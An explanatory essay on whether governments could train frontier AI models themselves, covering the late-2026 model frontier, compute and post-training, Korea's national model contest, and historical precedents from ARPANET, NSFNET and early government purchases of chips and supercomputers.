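# Can governments build frontier AI themselves? Public supercomputing, the internet precedent and large training runs

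## What is to be replicated, and what counts as doing it from scratch

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at a given date. People use them to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Private companies build all of the leading ones. But governments have run very large computers since the 1940s, and public agencies paid for much of the early computing and networking research that companies later turned into industries. Could an energy department or a defence ministry now build a model as capable as the best commercial ones, using its own sites and budget?

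Whether a government can produce a frontier model depends partly on engineering and money and partly on what "produce" means, because a ministry can obtain a working model in several quite different ways.

### The frontier in December 2026

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run or adapt the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves, while anyone may download the weights of open-weight models. Any list of leading models goes out of date within weeks. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, ranked the closed models on 17 November 2026. For open-weight models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score.

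| Model | Developer | Weights | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | closed | first in the Artificial Analysis index |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | closed | second |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google (US) | closed | third |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | closed | fourth, one point behind Gemini |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | open | 93 days behind on 3 December |
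| Ergo | Amazon (US) | open | 177 days behind on 3 December |

The order of the top models depends on the test, so a ministry that wants to "match the frontier" would have to say on which tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also has those two models leading, on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology. That benchmark deliberately excludes government work.

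A government would also have to specify whether it aims to match the best models on sale or the best models companies hold internally, which are stronger. In early December Anthropic published scores for three internal models, from August, September and November. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes the November model as a marked jump over Fable 5.2. A state laboratory that matched the best model on the market would still be behind the company that makes it.

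Lawmakers have tended to define the frontier by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run. The EU AI Act, the best-known case, applies its extra duties for models with "systemic risk" to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). Compute is easy to count, but it has become a poor guide to capability. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far less (reported by 机器之心). The frontier is better defined by what the leading models can do on a given date, because a state could pass a legal compute threshold and remain far behind the leaders, or might reach them with a smaller run than outsiders assume.

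### What goes into a model

The most visible requirement is hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the leading AI machine in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew some 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. The paper also found that the speed of the leading machines was doubling every nine months, so a government aiming for the frontier now would need a faster machine than Colossus.

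The next input is data, which includes text, computer code, images and, increasingly, the output of other models. Developers collect it, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use.

Pre-training turns the data into a raw model. The weights start as random numbers. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, reads off the probability p it assigned to the word or word-fragment that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise p. Repeating this over trillions of fragments lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p. Developers often quote the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers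 can use it to forecast how strong a model will be when pre-training ends.

A raw model does little reliably except continue text, and post-training makes it useful. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good scores. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills this stage teaches. Post-training can take very little compute for what it adds. OpenAI's o1 far outscored the earlier GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests after a small amount of such training, and Epoch AI judges that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have gained almost nothing. This is one reason total FLOP is a misleading measure. A government that builds a large supercomputer has the compute for pre-training, but it still needs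 people who know how to build the tasks and graders for post-training.

Most of the computing happens before the run that produces the finished model. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. It puts the share at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. These estimates have wide error bars and count dollars, not operations, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Even so, all three companies, which differ greatly in size, spent most of the money on work other than the final runs. A ministry that budgets for only one training run has left out that work.

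A more hopeful reading is that a latecomer who learns what worked can skip much of the exploration the leaders did. MiniMax's higher share fits this reading but Z.ai's does not, so Denain and Wu leave the question open.

The last ingredient is staff, but frontier developers now also use their own models to develop the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic measured this itself, but if the figure is even roughly right, a state team without access to a frontier model lacks some of its competitors' labour as well as their hardware.

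### Public supercomputers and AI supercomputers

High-performance computing (HPC) is the use of very large shared computers, mostly for scientific simulation. Public bodies run much of it. In the United States, the Department of Energy places its biggest machines at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The government owns these research sites, and contractors usually operate them. European governments buy machines jointly through EuroHPC, and in Japan the research institute RIKEN hosts the country's flagship supercomputer.

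Simulating the weather, a fusion plasma or a nuclear warhead means dividing space into cells and computing each cell's state in small time steps. Each step starts from the result of the last, so rounding errors can build up. Scientists therefore usually work in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits. Training a neural network can use much less precise numbers, because each adjustment of the weights is already a noisy estimate from a small sample of the data, and a little rounding rarely matters. Pilz and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2025, AI training moved from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit, which keeps about three digits, and partly to 8-bit, which keeps one or two. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so a chip processes more of them per second. A machine's speed at 64-bit simulation is therefore a poor guide to how fast it would train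 a model.

The two kinds of work also use a machine differently. A public HPC centre serves hundreds of research groups. They apply for time, a committee awards it, and scheduling software runs their jobs side by side for hours or days. A frontier training run is a single job that can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. The chips exchange results continually, and one failure can halt them all until engineers restart from the last saved copy. An energy department could give its best machine to such a run, but its climate scientists and weapons designers would then have to wait. The decision is therefore about the laboratory's mission as much as its equipment.

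Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer in a way that covers both public and company machines. It is a system on one campus that can support large-scale model training. It must contain chips suited to AI and, when it starts up, have at least 1% of the speed of the fastest such system then running. Many public machines qualify. Oak Ridge's Summit, with 27,648 Nvidia chips, led the world by this measure at the start of 2019, although scientists used it and its contemporaries mainly for research and not for large training runs. The 1% threshold is generous, so a laboratory that owns an AI supercomputer may have only a hundredth of the leader's speed. By 2025 companies held about four-fifths of the total computing power of these systems.

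### What "from scratch" has to mean

South Korea has had to decide in practice what counts as building a model from scratch. In June 2025 its government announced a contest among companies to build a domestic frontier model, which SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, nicknamed the national AI tournament. The Ministry of Science and ICT wanted a model whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training. Digital Today reported that a foreign model with some extra training would not qualify, however well it performed.

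Naver Cloud, one of five entrants, built its model around a ready-made vision encoder from Alibaba's open Qwen model. A vision encoder turns images into numbers a language model can use. The licence allowed this, but the ministry disqualified Naver in January 2026 because it required entrants to train from newly initialised weights. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) describes the rest of the test. Developers may use open-source tools, but the architecture, data and training process must be their own, and no outside licence may limit what the state does with the result.

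That is close to what "from scratch" has to mean for any government: the developer chooses the data, the design and the training recipe, and trains the weights from a random start, without using another developer's model. The boundary is not sharp, because a company can begin with random weights and then train on answers harvested from a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way. The company trains the weights of such a model itself, but much of what they encode comes from the rival's model. The term also does not cover hardware. When Korea commissioned a separate "sovereign" model for cybersecurity in September 2026, the government's contribution was to include up to 256 Nvidia processors, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI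 model for cybersecurity* (2026).

### Four degrees of state capability

A state has the most control when it trains a model from scratch with its own staff. It knows what went into the model, can retrain it after finding a fault, and needs nobody's permission to use it for intelligence or weapons work. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) presents this as an example of full ownership. Such a state still has to keep staff whom companies would like to hire, and in nearly every case it depends on foreign chips.

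A government can also pay a contractor to train the model. Korea does this, and its ministry had ten outside specialists check the entrants' technical reports and training logs to verify what they had built. A buyer can set the purpose, supply secret data and demand the weights, but what it gets depends on the contract, and the skill stays with the firm. If the contractor loses interest, the state owns an aging model and has nobody to build the next one. There are also few suppliers. The cybersecurity contract went to a consortium led by Naver Cloud, which the same ministry had eliminated from the earlier contest eight months before.

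Adapting an open-weight model costs far less. The ministry downloads the weights, trains them further on its own documents and runs them on machines with no outside connection, so no vendor can switch the model off. The model will lag behind the frontier by an amount that varies with the task. By Raschka's count, the best open model was about three months behind in early December and the best American open model about six, though he adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. On cybersecurity, which a defence ministry cares about more than most, the gap in October was six to seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

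The other weakness is unclear provenance. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A ministry that adapts one of these models can test how it behaves but cannot check what data it was trained on. Because the leading open model comes from China, a Western defence ministry may find that hard to accept. The ministry also has no say over whether the next version will be open.

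The fourth course is to host a vendor's closed weights on government machines. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI ordinarily sell only access to their models, and the customer's software sends each request to the vendor's servers. Under a hosting agreement, the model runs inside the government's network, so secret material stays there and the service can keep running if an outside cable is cut. This is the quickest way for a state to get a frontier model, but the state learns almost nothing about how to make one. The vendor decides when to supply a newer version and, through the licence, what the customer may do with the current one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over such licence terms.

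In 2026, a state mostly trades control against capability. It can get the best model soonest by leaving the most control with a company, but if it wants full control, it must achieve the model's quality itself.

### Matching the frontier and moving it

Whether a state could achieve that quality and whether public computing advances technology are separate questions, but people often answer one with evidence about the other. A defence ministry might match Fable 5.2 on a sealed network without benefiting any outside firm or university. A public laboratory that never trains a competitive model might still save industry years of work by buying an unproven chip early or publishing a method that works.

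The two questions also need different evidence. Judging whether a state can match the frontier requires an inventory of its chips, power, data, people and time, and a comparison of test scores on a given date. To judge whether public computing drives technology, one needs an account of what would have happened without the public programme, which is much harder to get. The history of the internet bears mainly on the second question, because the agencies that paid for the early network did not have to catch up with companies already outspending them on the same thing.

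## How a government network became the commercial internet

The internet grew out of a project of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the Pentagon. ARPA's network started running in 1969. The last general-purpose backbone that the US government paid for closed in 1995, and by then companies could carry the traffic themselves. Public agencies and firms both contributed throughout those 26 years, in changing proportions.

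### ARPANET

Computers were scarce in the 1960s, and ARPA paid for many of the mainframes that university researchers used. According to Mowery and Simcoe's 2002 economic history, *Is the Internet a U.S. Invention?*, early networking research was mainly meant to let distant researchers share these machines. The military also wanted communications that were harder to knock out than the telephone system, which depended on central exchanges.

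Packet switching lets many users share one line and lets traffic go around a broken link. The sending computer cuts a message into small addressed packets, switches pass each packet along whatever route is available, and the receiving computer puts the message back together. A telephone call, by contrast, holds one circuit open from end to end for as long as it lasts. Leonard Kleinrock at MIT, Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory each worked out parts of the theory of packet switching in the early 1960s.

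In December 1968 ARPA hired Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a small engineering firm founded by MIT professors, to build the switches for the first network, ARPANET. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, leased out the long-distance lines. ARPANET at first connected three universities, a research institute and BBN, and by 1975 it had more than 100 nodes.

ARPA managed the work loosely. Greenstein (2011), in *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*, describes programme officers who picked strong researchers, gave them unusually large sums and set no dated milestones. In return, the researchers had to share their results and train students. They also had to use what they built, so they dropped poor ideas quickly. E-mail came out of this arrangement, although nobody at ARPA had asked for it. Robert Kahn, one of the agency's engineers, later said that ARPA would never have funded a network for e-mail.

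Nobody knows exactly what ARPANET cost. Greenstein estimates that ARPA's computing office spent no more than about $500 million in total between 1963 and 1986. Based on Mowery and Simcoe's figures, the total was higher, roughly $1.2 billion in 1987 dollars for 1964 to 1980 alone. Inflation explains part of the difference. Networking was one of the office's many projects, so ARPANET took only a fraction of either total.

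### TCP/IP and the split from the military

ARPANET's first protocol, the set of rules by which its computers exchanged data, could not easily join it to networks of a different design. In 1973 Kahn and Vinton Cerf, both funded by ARPA, devised a protocol that could, and it became TCP/IP. IP gives every packet an origin and a destination address in a standard format. TCP governs how computers send data and handle missing packets, including by resending them. Machines called gateways pass packets between physical networks, so each network can keep its own internal design.

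Cerf and Kahn published the specification in 1974, and anyone could build on it without paying. ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983. Around the same time, the University of California at Berkeley began including TCP/IP in its version of the Unix operating system, which universities could get for a nominal fee. AT&T's Bell Laboratories had developed Unix, but a 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the computer business and obliged it to license its patents, so it had licensed Unix to universities cheaply. The government therefore helped spread its own protocol through competition law as well as research grants.

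Also in 1983, the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network, MILNET, and left ARPANET to researchers. ARPA still did not want to support every academic who wanted a connection, and Greenstein notes that it worried about the security risk of admitting more civilians. Researchers without access had begun building their own networks, such as CSNET and BITNET. In 1985 ARPA handed part of the network to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science.

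### A backbone for supercomputers

NSF wanted a network because it was opening five supercomputer centres, at San Diego, Illinois, Cornell, Pittsburgh and Princeton, and most of the scientists who needed them worked elsewhere. The first NSFNET backbone, which went live in late 1986, linked those five centres and the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. NSF required TCP/IP, and any university that took its money for a connection had to open the network to all qualified users on campus.

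| Date | Network | Link speed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | ARPANET | up to 56 kilobits per second | over 100 nodes |
| Late 1986 | first NSFNET backbone | 56 kilobits per second | 6 sites |
| July 1988 | upgraded NSFNET | 1.5 megabits per second | 13 sites, 217 attached networks |
| Late 1991 | second upgrade | 45 megabits per second | 16 sites, over 3,500 networks |
| April 1995 | NSFNET at closure | 45 megabits per second | 50,766 networks in 93 countries |

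Most of these figures come from Merit Network's *NSFNET* (1995), the final report of the Michigan university consortium that ran the backbone from 1987. Merit was writing about its own success, so its claims about NSFNET's importance deserve some caution, but the counts are operating records. Merit counted networks, while Mowery and Simcoe count hosts (individual computers with a dedicated connection) and put the worldwide total at over 72 million by about 2000.

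Supercomputing soon accounted for only a minority of the network's use. Traffic had overloaded the first backbone by mid-1987, and Steve Wolff, who led the programme at NSF, told colleagues that he did not want a network only for the supercomputer centres. NSF paid for the national trunk lines and gave smaller grants to regional networks, which connected the campuses. The National Academies' *Realizing the Information Future* (1994) counts more than a dozen regional networks that started this way.

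NSF could not afford all of this, so it wrote its 1987 call for bids to attract companies. Merit won with IBM and the long-distance carrier MCI as partners. NSF paid $57.9 million over seven and a half years, and the state of Michigan added $5 million. IBM supplied the switching computers and software, and MCI supplied the lines at reduced rates. According to Merit Network, both companies put in far more staff time and equipment than they had promised.

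The companies expected to learn something they could sell. IBM's mainframes worked poorly with university networks, and its engineers needed experience with TCP/IP. MCI knew only voice traffic. When Merit complained that half of its packets were disappearing, MCI's technicians tested the line by telephone standards and reported that it looked good, so they had to learn a different way to check a circuit. No suitable commercial routers existed for the 1991 upgrade, so IBM built some. The work took twice as long as the first upgrade, and some engineers worked more than a hundred hours a week.

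### Letting the companies in

NSF's acceptable use policy limited the NSFNET backbone to research and education, so a company could connect for research but could not do business over it. The rule became awkward as regional networks looked for paying customers. Merit's staff used Ford as an example, asking whether somebody would have to build a second network just for the carmaker if it wanted to join Michigan's.

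The ban had two opposite effects. Mowery and Simcoe credit it with encouraging private backbones, because anyone who wanted to carry business traffic needed separate lines. Three such carriers started between 1987 and 1989. In his 2011 chapter, Greenstein stresses the drawback that hardly anyone had tried commerce on the network, and nobody knew how carriers should charge each other for exchanging traffic.

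The move to commercial service also caused a dispute. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a non-profit company, Advanced Network & Services, to run the backbone under subcontract, and the next year the company formed a profit-making arm. New providers such as PSI complained that NSF was subsidising a competitor, and universities feared higher prices. Congress and NSF's inspector general questioned the arrangement.

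Mowery and Simcoe date the formal end of the ban to 1991. Greenstein's *Commercialization of the Internet* (2001) dates it to a 1992 law that gave companies more certainty that they could trade over publicly funded equipment. Wolff had already decided that the government no longer needed to operate the network. He compared the network to the campus computing centres that NSF had supported in earlier decades and stopped supporting once universities could buy the same services commercially.

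NSF shut down the NSFNET backbone on 30 April 1995. Telephone companies took over the points where commercial networks exchanged traffic. NSF kept subsidising the regional networks in declining amounts for four years, and they used the money to buy service from private carriers. NSF also paid MCI to run a faster research network among the five supercomputer centres, returning to NSFNET's original purpose.

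### From Mosaic to Netscape

Meanwhile, in 1991, Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau released the World Wide Web's document format and retrieval protocol at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Switzerland, which governments also fund. They wanted to help physicists find papers. Early browsers reached few people outside research.

Marc Andreessen wrote the Mosaic web browser as a student at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, one of NSF's five centres. The centre gave the program away, and web traffic grew by a factor of 3,416 in 1993, the first year Mosaic was available.

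Mosaic ran on ordinary desktop computers and did not need a supercomputer's speed, though it is a popular example of what public supercomputing has done for industry. The centre gave programmers a fast connection, a community of users and the freedom to work on something with no obvious buyer. A well-connected university department without a supercomputer might have done as well. The case is therefore a stronger argument for funding such institutions than for funding their hardware.

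The University of Illinois licensed Mosaic to several firms. Netscape, founded to sell a version of it, went public in August 1995. By Mowery and Simcoe's account, the company then had little besides Andreessen's talent and a fast-growing number of users. The offering succeeded and drew investors to other internet companies. American venture capital for information technology rose from $3.3 billion in 1995 to more than $20 billion in 1999. The government had supplied nothing on that scale. NSF spent about $200 million on the internet over roughly ten years.

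### Why the handover went smoothly

Little went wrong when the internet became commercial, and Greenstein examined why in a 2001 study. Many technologies developed under government management do badly when they reach the market. The supersonic airliner, for example, met its engineering targets but could cover its running costs on only a few routes. In 1992 an informed observer would have expected trouble for the internet too, because academics had built it for their own needs and rarely had to collect revenue.

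His answer starts with how universities gave people access. A typical campus had a bank of modems for incoming calls, a server to check who was calling, a router and a line to the backbone. A few students or technicians could run the system. An entrepreneur could copy it, add billing software and start selling access. A few hundred subscribers covered the costs, so an internet provider could survive in a small town that no national company wanted to serve.

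Universities had also bought most of their equipment from commercial suppliers, and Greenstein thinks this mattered a great deal. No separate industry had developed to make special goods for the government, and the makers of routers and modems could sell the same products to the new providers. Much of that business went to young firms such as Cisco and 3Com, which built for open standards, while older computer makers still favoured their own standards.

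Telephone regulation also helped. Most Americans paid nothing extra for a local call, so they could stay online for hours. The Federal Communications Commission exempted internet providers from the per-minute charges that long-distance carriers paid to local telephone companies. By 1998 more than 92% of the US population could reach at least seven providers with a local call. AT&T opened its own service in 1995 and soon had a million customers, but it never dominated the market.

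Greenstein's later chapter reports that Americans paid $39 billion for internet access in 2006. Universities paid for most of their own equipment, and private firms spent vastly more than the government on the computers and lines that made the network useful, so the difference between that $39 billion and NSF's $200 million is not a return on public research.

### Why it happened in the United States

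American researchers were not clearly first. Davies proposed a national network for Britain in 1965, but he could not show officials a quick commercial use, and they funded only one site. France's CYCLADES network was running in 1972, and its handling of packets anticipated TCP/IP, but the network ran short of money and closed in 1978.

The economists Mowery and Simcoe conclude that the United States led because of the size and structure of its effort. ARPANET crossed a continent and joined different kinds of institution from the start. Several agencies funded overlapping projects, which was wasteful but preserved alternatives. Small firms such as BBN won important contracts. Federal money also built up the university departments that trained the engineers. Between 1976 and 1995, US government spending on computer science research rose from $180 million to $960 million a year in 1995 dollars.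 The evidence for the scale argument is incomplete because Mowery and Simcoe had no figures for what other governments spent on networking. They rely mostly on the size of the networks to infer that the US effort was larger.

They also attribute the American lead after 1985 to antitrust cases that had weakened AT&T and to a huge single-language market full of personal computers, many of them already on office networks. International comparisons support the point about telephone policy. The four rich countries with unmetered local calls (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) all had many internet hosts per person. Finland, where dozens of telephone companies had competed for much of the century, had even more per person than the United States.

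### Would it have happened anyway?

AT&T was the private company best placed to build a national data network, but it had little reason to. Its business depended on circuits, and packet switching threatened its hold on the market. The 1956 settlement and later rulings also restricted what it could do in computing. Its absence is therefore better evidence of how a regulated monopoly behaved than of what an open market would have produced.

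Other companies also built networks. IBM and Digital Equipment sold systems based on their own protocols. CompuServe opened a commercial online service for home computers in 1979, and Prodigy and America Online followed in the mid-1980s. Each ran its own network, and at first their customers could not reach the internet. The larger services hesitated to offer full access because it would make their exclusive content less valuable, and they offered it only when the internet had too many users to ignore. Without a public network, many Americans would probably still have had e-mail and online shopping by the late 1990s, but spread across rival systems.

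Public backing was not enough to produce an open network, as France's Minitel service shows. Launched in 1981, Minitel offered banking, travel booking and a telephone directory years before the web existed. It worked well within France, but its proprietary design made new services harder to develop, and it never spread as the web did.

TCP/IP also had rivals as a common standard. International bodies were drafting a set of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), and the established telephone operators promoted a protocol called X.25. Mowery and Simcoe regard the outcome as uncertain through the 1980s. When NSF required TCP/IP, the standard gained many users, and each new user made it more attractive to others. If NSF had chosen differently, another standard might have connected the world's networks, though probably later and perhaps on terms that suited the telephone companies.

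NSF was lucky that the web took off just as the restrictions ended. Greenstein thinks that if the browser had come a few years later, the internet would have grown more slowly but would still have become a substantial business, because households and companies wanted e-mail.

Some writers give government much less credit. Gordon Crovitz argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the internet's government origin is a legend and that Xerox's research laboratory deserves more recognition. Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet* replies that he misunderstands the internet, which is a set of protocols for joining distant networks. Xerox did invent Ethernet, which Mowery and Simcoe rank with TCP/IP in importance for the internet's spread, but Ethernet links computers within a building rather than joining distant networks. Langlois (2015) makes a better case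 in *The Internet as Collective Invention*. He sees a spontaneous process with many contributors, which government influenced in various uncoordinated ways. Greenstein also calls the early internet a collective invention, but in his account ARPA chose many of the inventors, paid them and made them share their work.

The failed and partial alternatives suggest that public money produced a general-purpose network some years sooner and made it much more likely to be open, though private firms might still have built one without that money.

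### Conditions for a successful transfer

Six conditions helped the internet move from government to industry, and each is specific enough to check against another technology, such as large AI training runs. Because the internet is only one case, it cannot show that all six were necessary, and a technology that does not meet one of them might still reach the market another way.

1. When the public programme begins, no firm sells an equivalent, and the agency pays for a working system large enough for many institutions to use. ARPANET met this condition. Davies's one-site network in Britain did not.
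2. People outside the agency use the system for everyday work before it goes on sale, and their needs resemble those of later customers. E-mail and file transfer moved from universities to businesses with little change.
3. Anyone can make compatible products from published specifications, without permission or a fee. TCP/IP allowed this and Minitel's design did not.
4. Commercial suppliers already build and run much of the system, using products and skills that they can sell elsewhere. IBM, MCI and the router makers were in this position before NSFNET closed.
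5. A newcomer can start small and can obtain what it cannot make itself on fair terms. An internet provider needed a few hundred customers, some modems and telephone lines at regulated prices.
6. The agency lifts its limits on commercial use and closes its own service once firms can replace it. NSF did the first in 1991 or 1992 and the second in 1995.

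## Government as first buyer of chips and supercomputers

ARPA and the National Science Foundation helped create the internet mainly by paying for research and for a working network. US agencies also helped the chip and computer industries by buying early products at prices that few civilian customers would have paid, and the makers learned to produce them more cheaply.

### How an early order lowers the price

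A new chip is expensive partly because most copies of it don't work. A factory prints several hundred copies of a circuit on a thin disc of silicon, cuts the disc up and discards the faulty ones. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the chip industry, reports that typically about 9% of copies work for a new design and 26% for a mature one. If each disc costs the same to process, that improvement alone cuts the cost of a working chip by nearly two-thirds.

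The learning curve is a formula for this kind of improvement. Each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles, unit cost falls to a fixed fraction r of what it was:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where b = −log₂ r

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) cites a 20 to 30% fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative output for early semiconductors, which puts r between 0.7 and 0.8.

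Suppose a firm has made 10,000 chips, the next one will cost $50, and computer makers will not pay more than $10. If cost falls by 25% with each doubling of cumulative output (r = 0.75), b is about 0.415. Cost has to fall by a factor of five, so cumulative output has to grow by a factor of 5^(1/0.415), or about 48. If the government buys the 470,000 or so chips in between at cost, it pays $7.4 million for chips worth $4.7 million to computer makers. The extra $2.7 million is the cost of opening the civilian market. These figures depend heavily on r, which nobody knows in advance. Cumulative output would have to grow 148-fold if cost fell by 20% per doubling, but only 23-fold if it fell by 30%.

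A firm may hesitate to bear the early losses itself because, as Slomovic points out, rivals can enter once the market exists and push the price down until the pioneer no longer makes a profit.

The formula probably overstates how much an order lowers prices. Chip prices also fell because silicon wafers got larger and firms moved assembly to low-wage countries, and some of those changes would have happened without the extra volume. Lower prices also increase sales, so higher volume is partly a result of falling prices.

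### Minuteman and Apollo

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first in 1958, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild soon worked out how to manufacture them. Kilby had no government funding, though he knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each funding their own miniaturisation schemes, and his device did not fit any of them.

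Civilian buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits. IBM, the biggest private customer of every major chip maker, left them out of its new System/360 computers. But in 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo moon missions would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both agencies took a considerable risk on an unproven part. Slomovic credits these two decisions with moving the chips into large-scale production.

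| Year | All US shipments ($ million) | Bought by government ($ million) | Government share | Bought by others ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are partly estimates, and another series that Mowery reproduces puts the 1965 share at only 55%, but the share falls in both. Government purchases rose every year, but civilian sales grew faster. By 1978 the government was buying a tenth of the chips sold in the United States.

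Chip prices fell quickly over the same years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computer used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) listed a simple Fairchild logic chip at 99 cents. These were different products, so the comparison is loose, but a 99-cent chip could go into ordinary commercial equipment.

Apollo bought only $4 million to $6 million worth of chips, while the government as a whole had bought $54 million worth by the end of 1964, so much of the demand must have come from less famous programmes. The museum says that Minuteman overtook Apollo as the largest single buyer by 1965. North American Aviation's Autonetics division built the missile's guidance system, and BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported that a division of the company ordered $16 million worth of integrated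 circuits in April of that year. The order equalled a fifth of the year's shipments.

The way the government bought chips also helped. The armed forces would not rely on one factory. They made each supplier find a second firm that could produce an identical chip, which required the two firms to exchange designs and manufacturing know-how. The Pentagon was also willing to buy from newcomers. In 1959 new firms received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63% of all semiconductor sales. Mowery compares the prospect of a large order to a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a product that met military needs.

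The chip would probably have reached civilian markets anyway. Computer makers also wanted smaller and more reliable circuits, and AT&T had developed the transistor for its telephone network without any military order. European defence ministries, unlike the Pentagon, gave most of their contracts to established suppliers. They also spent far less, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of how ministries chose suppliers from the effect of how much they spent. The evidence suggests that military orders brought the chip to civilian markets sooner, by sustaining the industry through the two or three years when it had almost no other customers.

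### The same buyer twenty years later

In the 1970s the Pentagon found that its chips were falling behind commercial ones. Military parts had to survive heat and radiation, and a supplier had to keep making the same part for as long as the weapon stayed in service. Chip makers preferred to make chips for calculators and computers, which sold in larger and steadier numbers. By 1979 the military accounted for only about 10% of semiconductor sales.

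The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme. Mowery reports that officials planned to spend about $200 million over six years, but the programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Intel refused to take part and developed its 80486 processor, with more than a million transistors, for the commercial market. Slomovic reported in 1988 that only one weapon system, the F-111D jet, was receiving the new chips. Managers of other weapons did not want to risk their schedules on an untried part, although NASA and the Air Force had taken that risk in 1962. The Pentagon also restricted civilian use of the technology to keep it from the Soviet Union, which limited sales that might have lowered its price.

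### Control Data and Cray

Early computers also went to the government first. In 1953 IBM and a smaller firm, Engineering Research Associates, began volume production, which then meant about twenty machines each. All of them went to defence customers, according to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005). In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, ordered a computer called Stretch from IBM. It was meant to be about ten times faster than anything on sale.

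Stretch was a disappointment as a product, but IBM reused much of it. The company used its transistor circuits in the 7090 line of scientific computers, and System/360 adopted its 8-bit byte and its method of stopping one program from overwriting another's memory. The council found that government repeatedly bought nearly all of a small production run, and the technology appeared in commercial machines a generation or two later.

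Seymour Cray, who started his career at Engineering Research Associates, designed the machines that led the field for the next two decades. He worked first at Control Data and from 1972 at his own company, Cray Research. The intelligence agencies helped fund Control Data's first commercial computer, and Los Alamos received the first Cray-1 in 1976. Civilian engineers with big enough problems also had good reason to want these machines, because Control Data's 6600 and the Cray-1 cost no more per calculation than the most economical ordinary computers of their day, which in the Cray-1's case was the Apple II.

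Civilian customers also needed programs to run, while the weapons laboratories wrote their own. Some of the laboratories' software later reached the market and made the machines easier to sell. Livermore wrote DYNA3D in the 1970s to simulate underground nuclear tests and missile strikes on bunkers, and its commercial successor, LS-DYNA, simulates car crashes.

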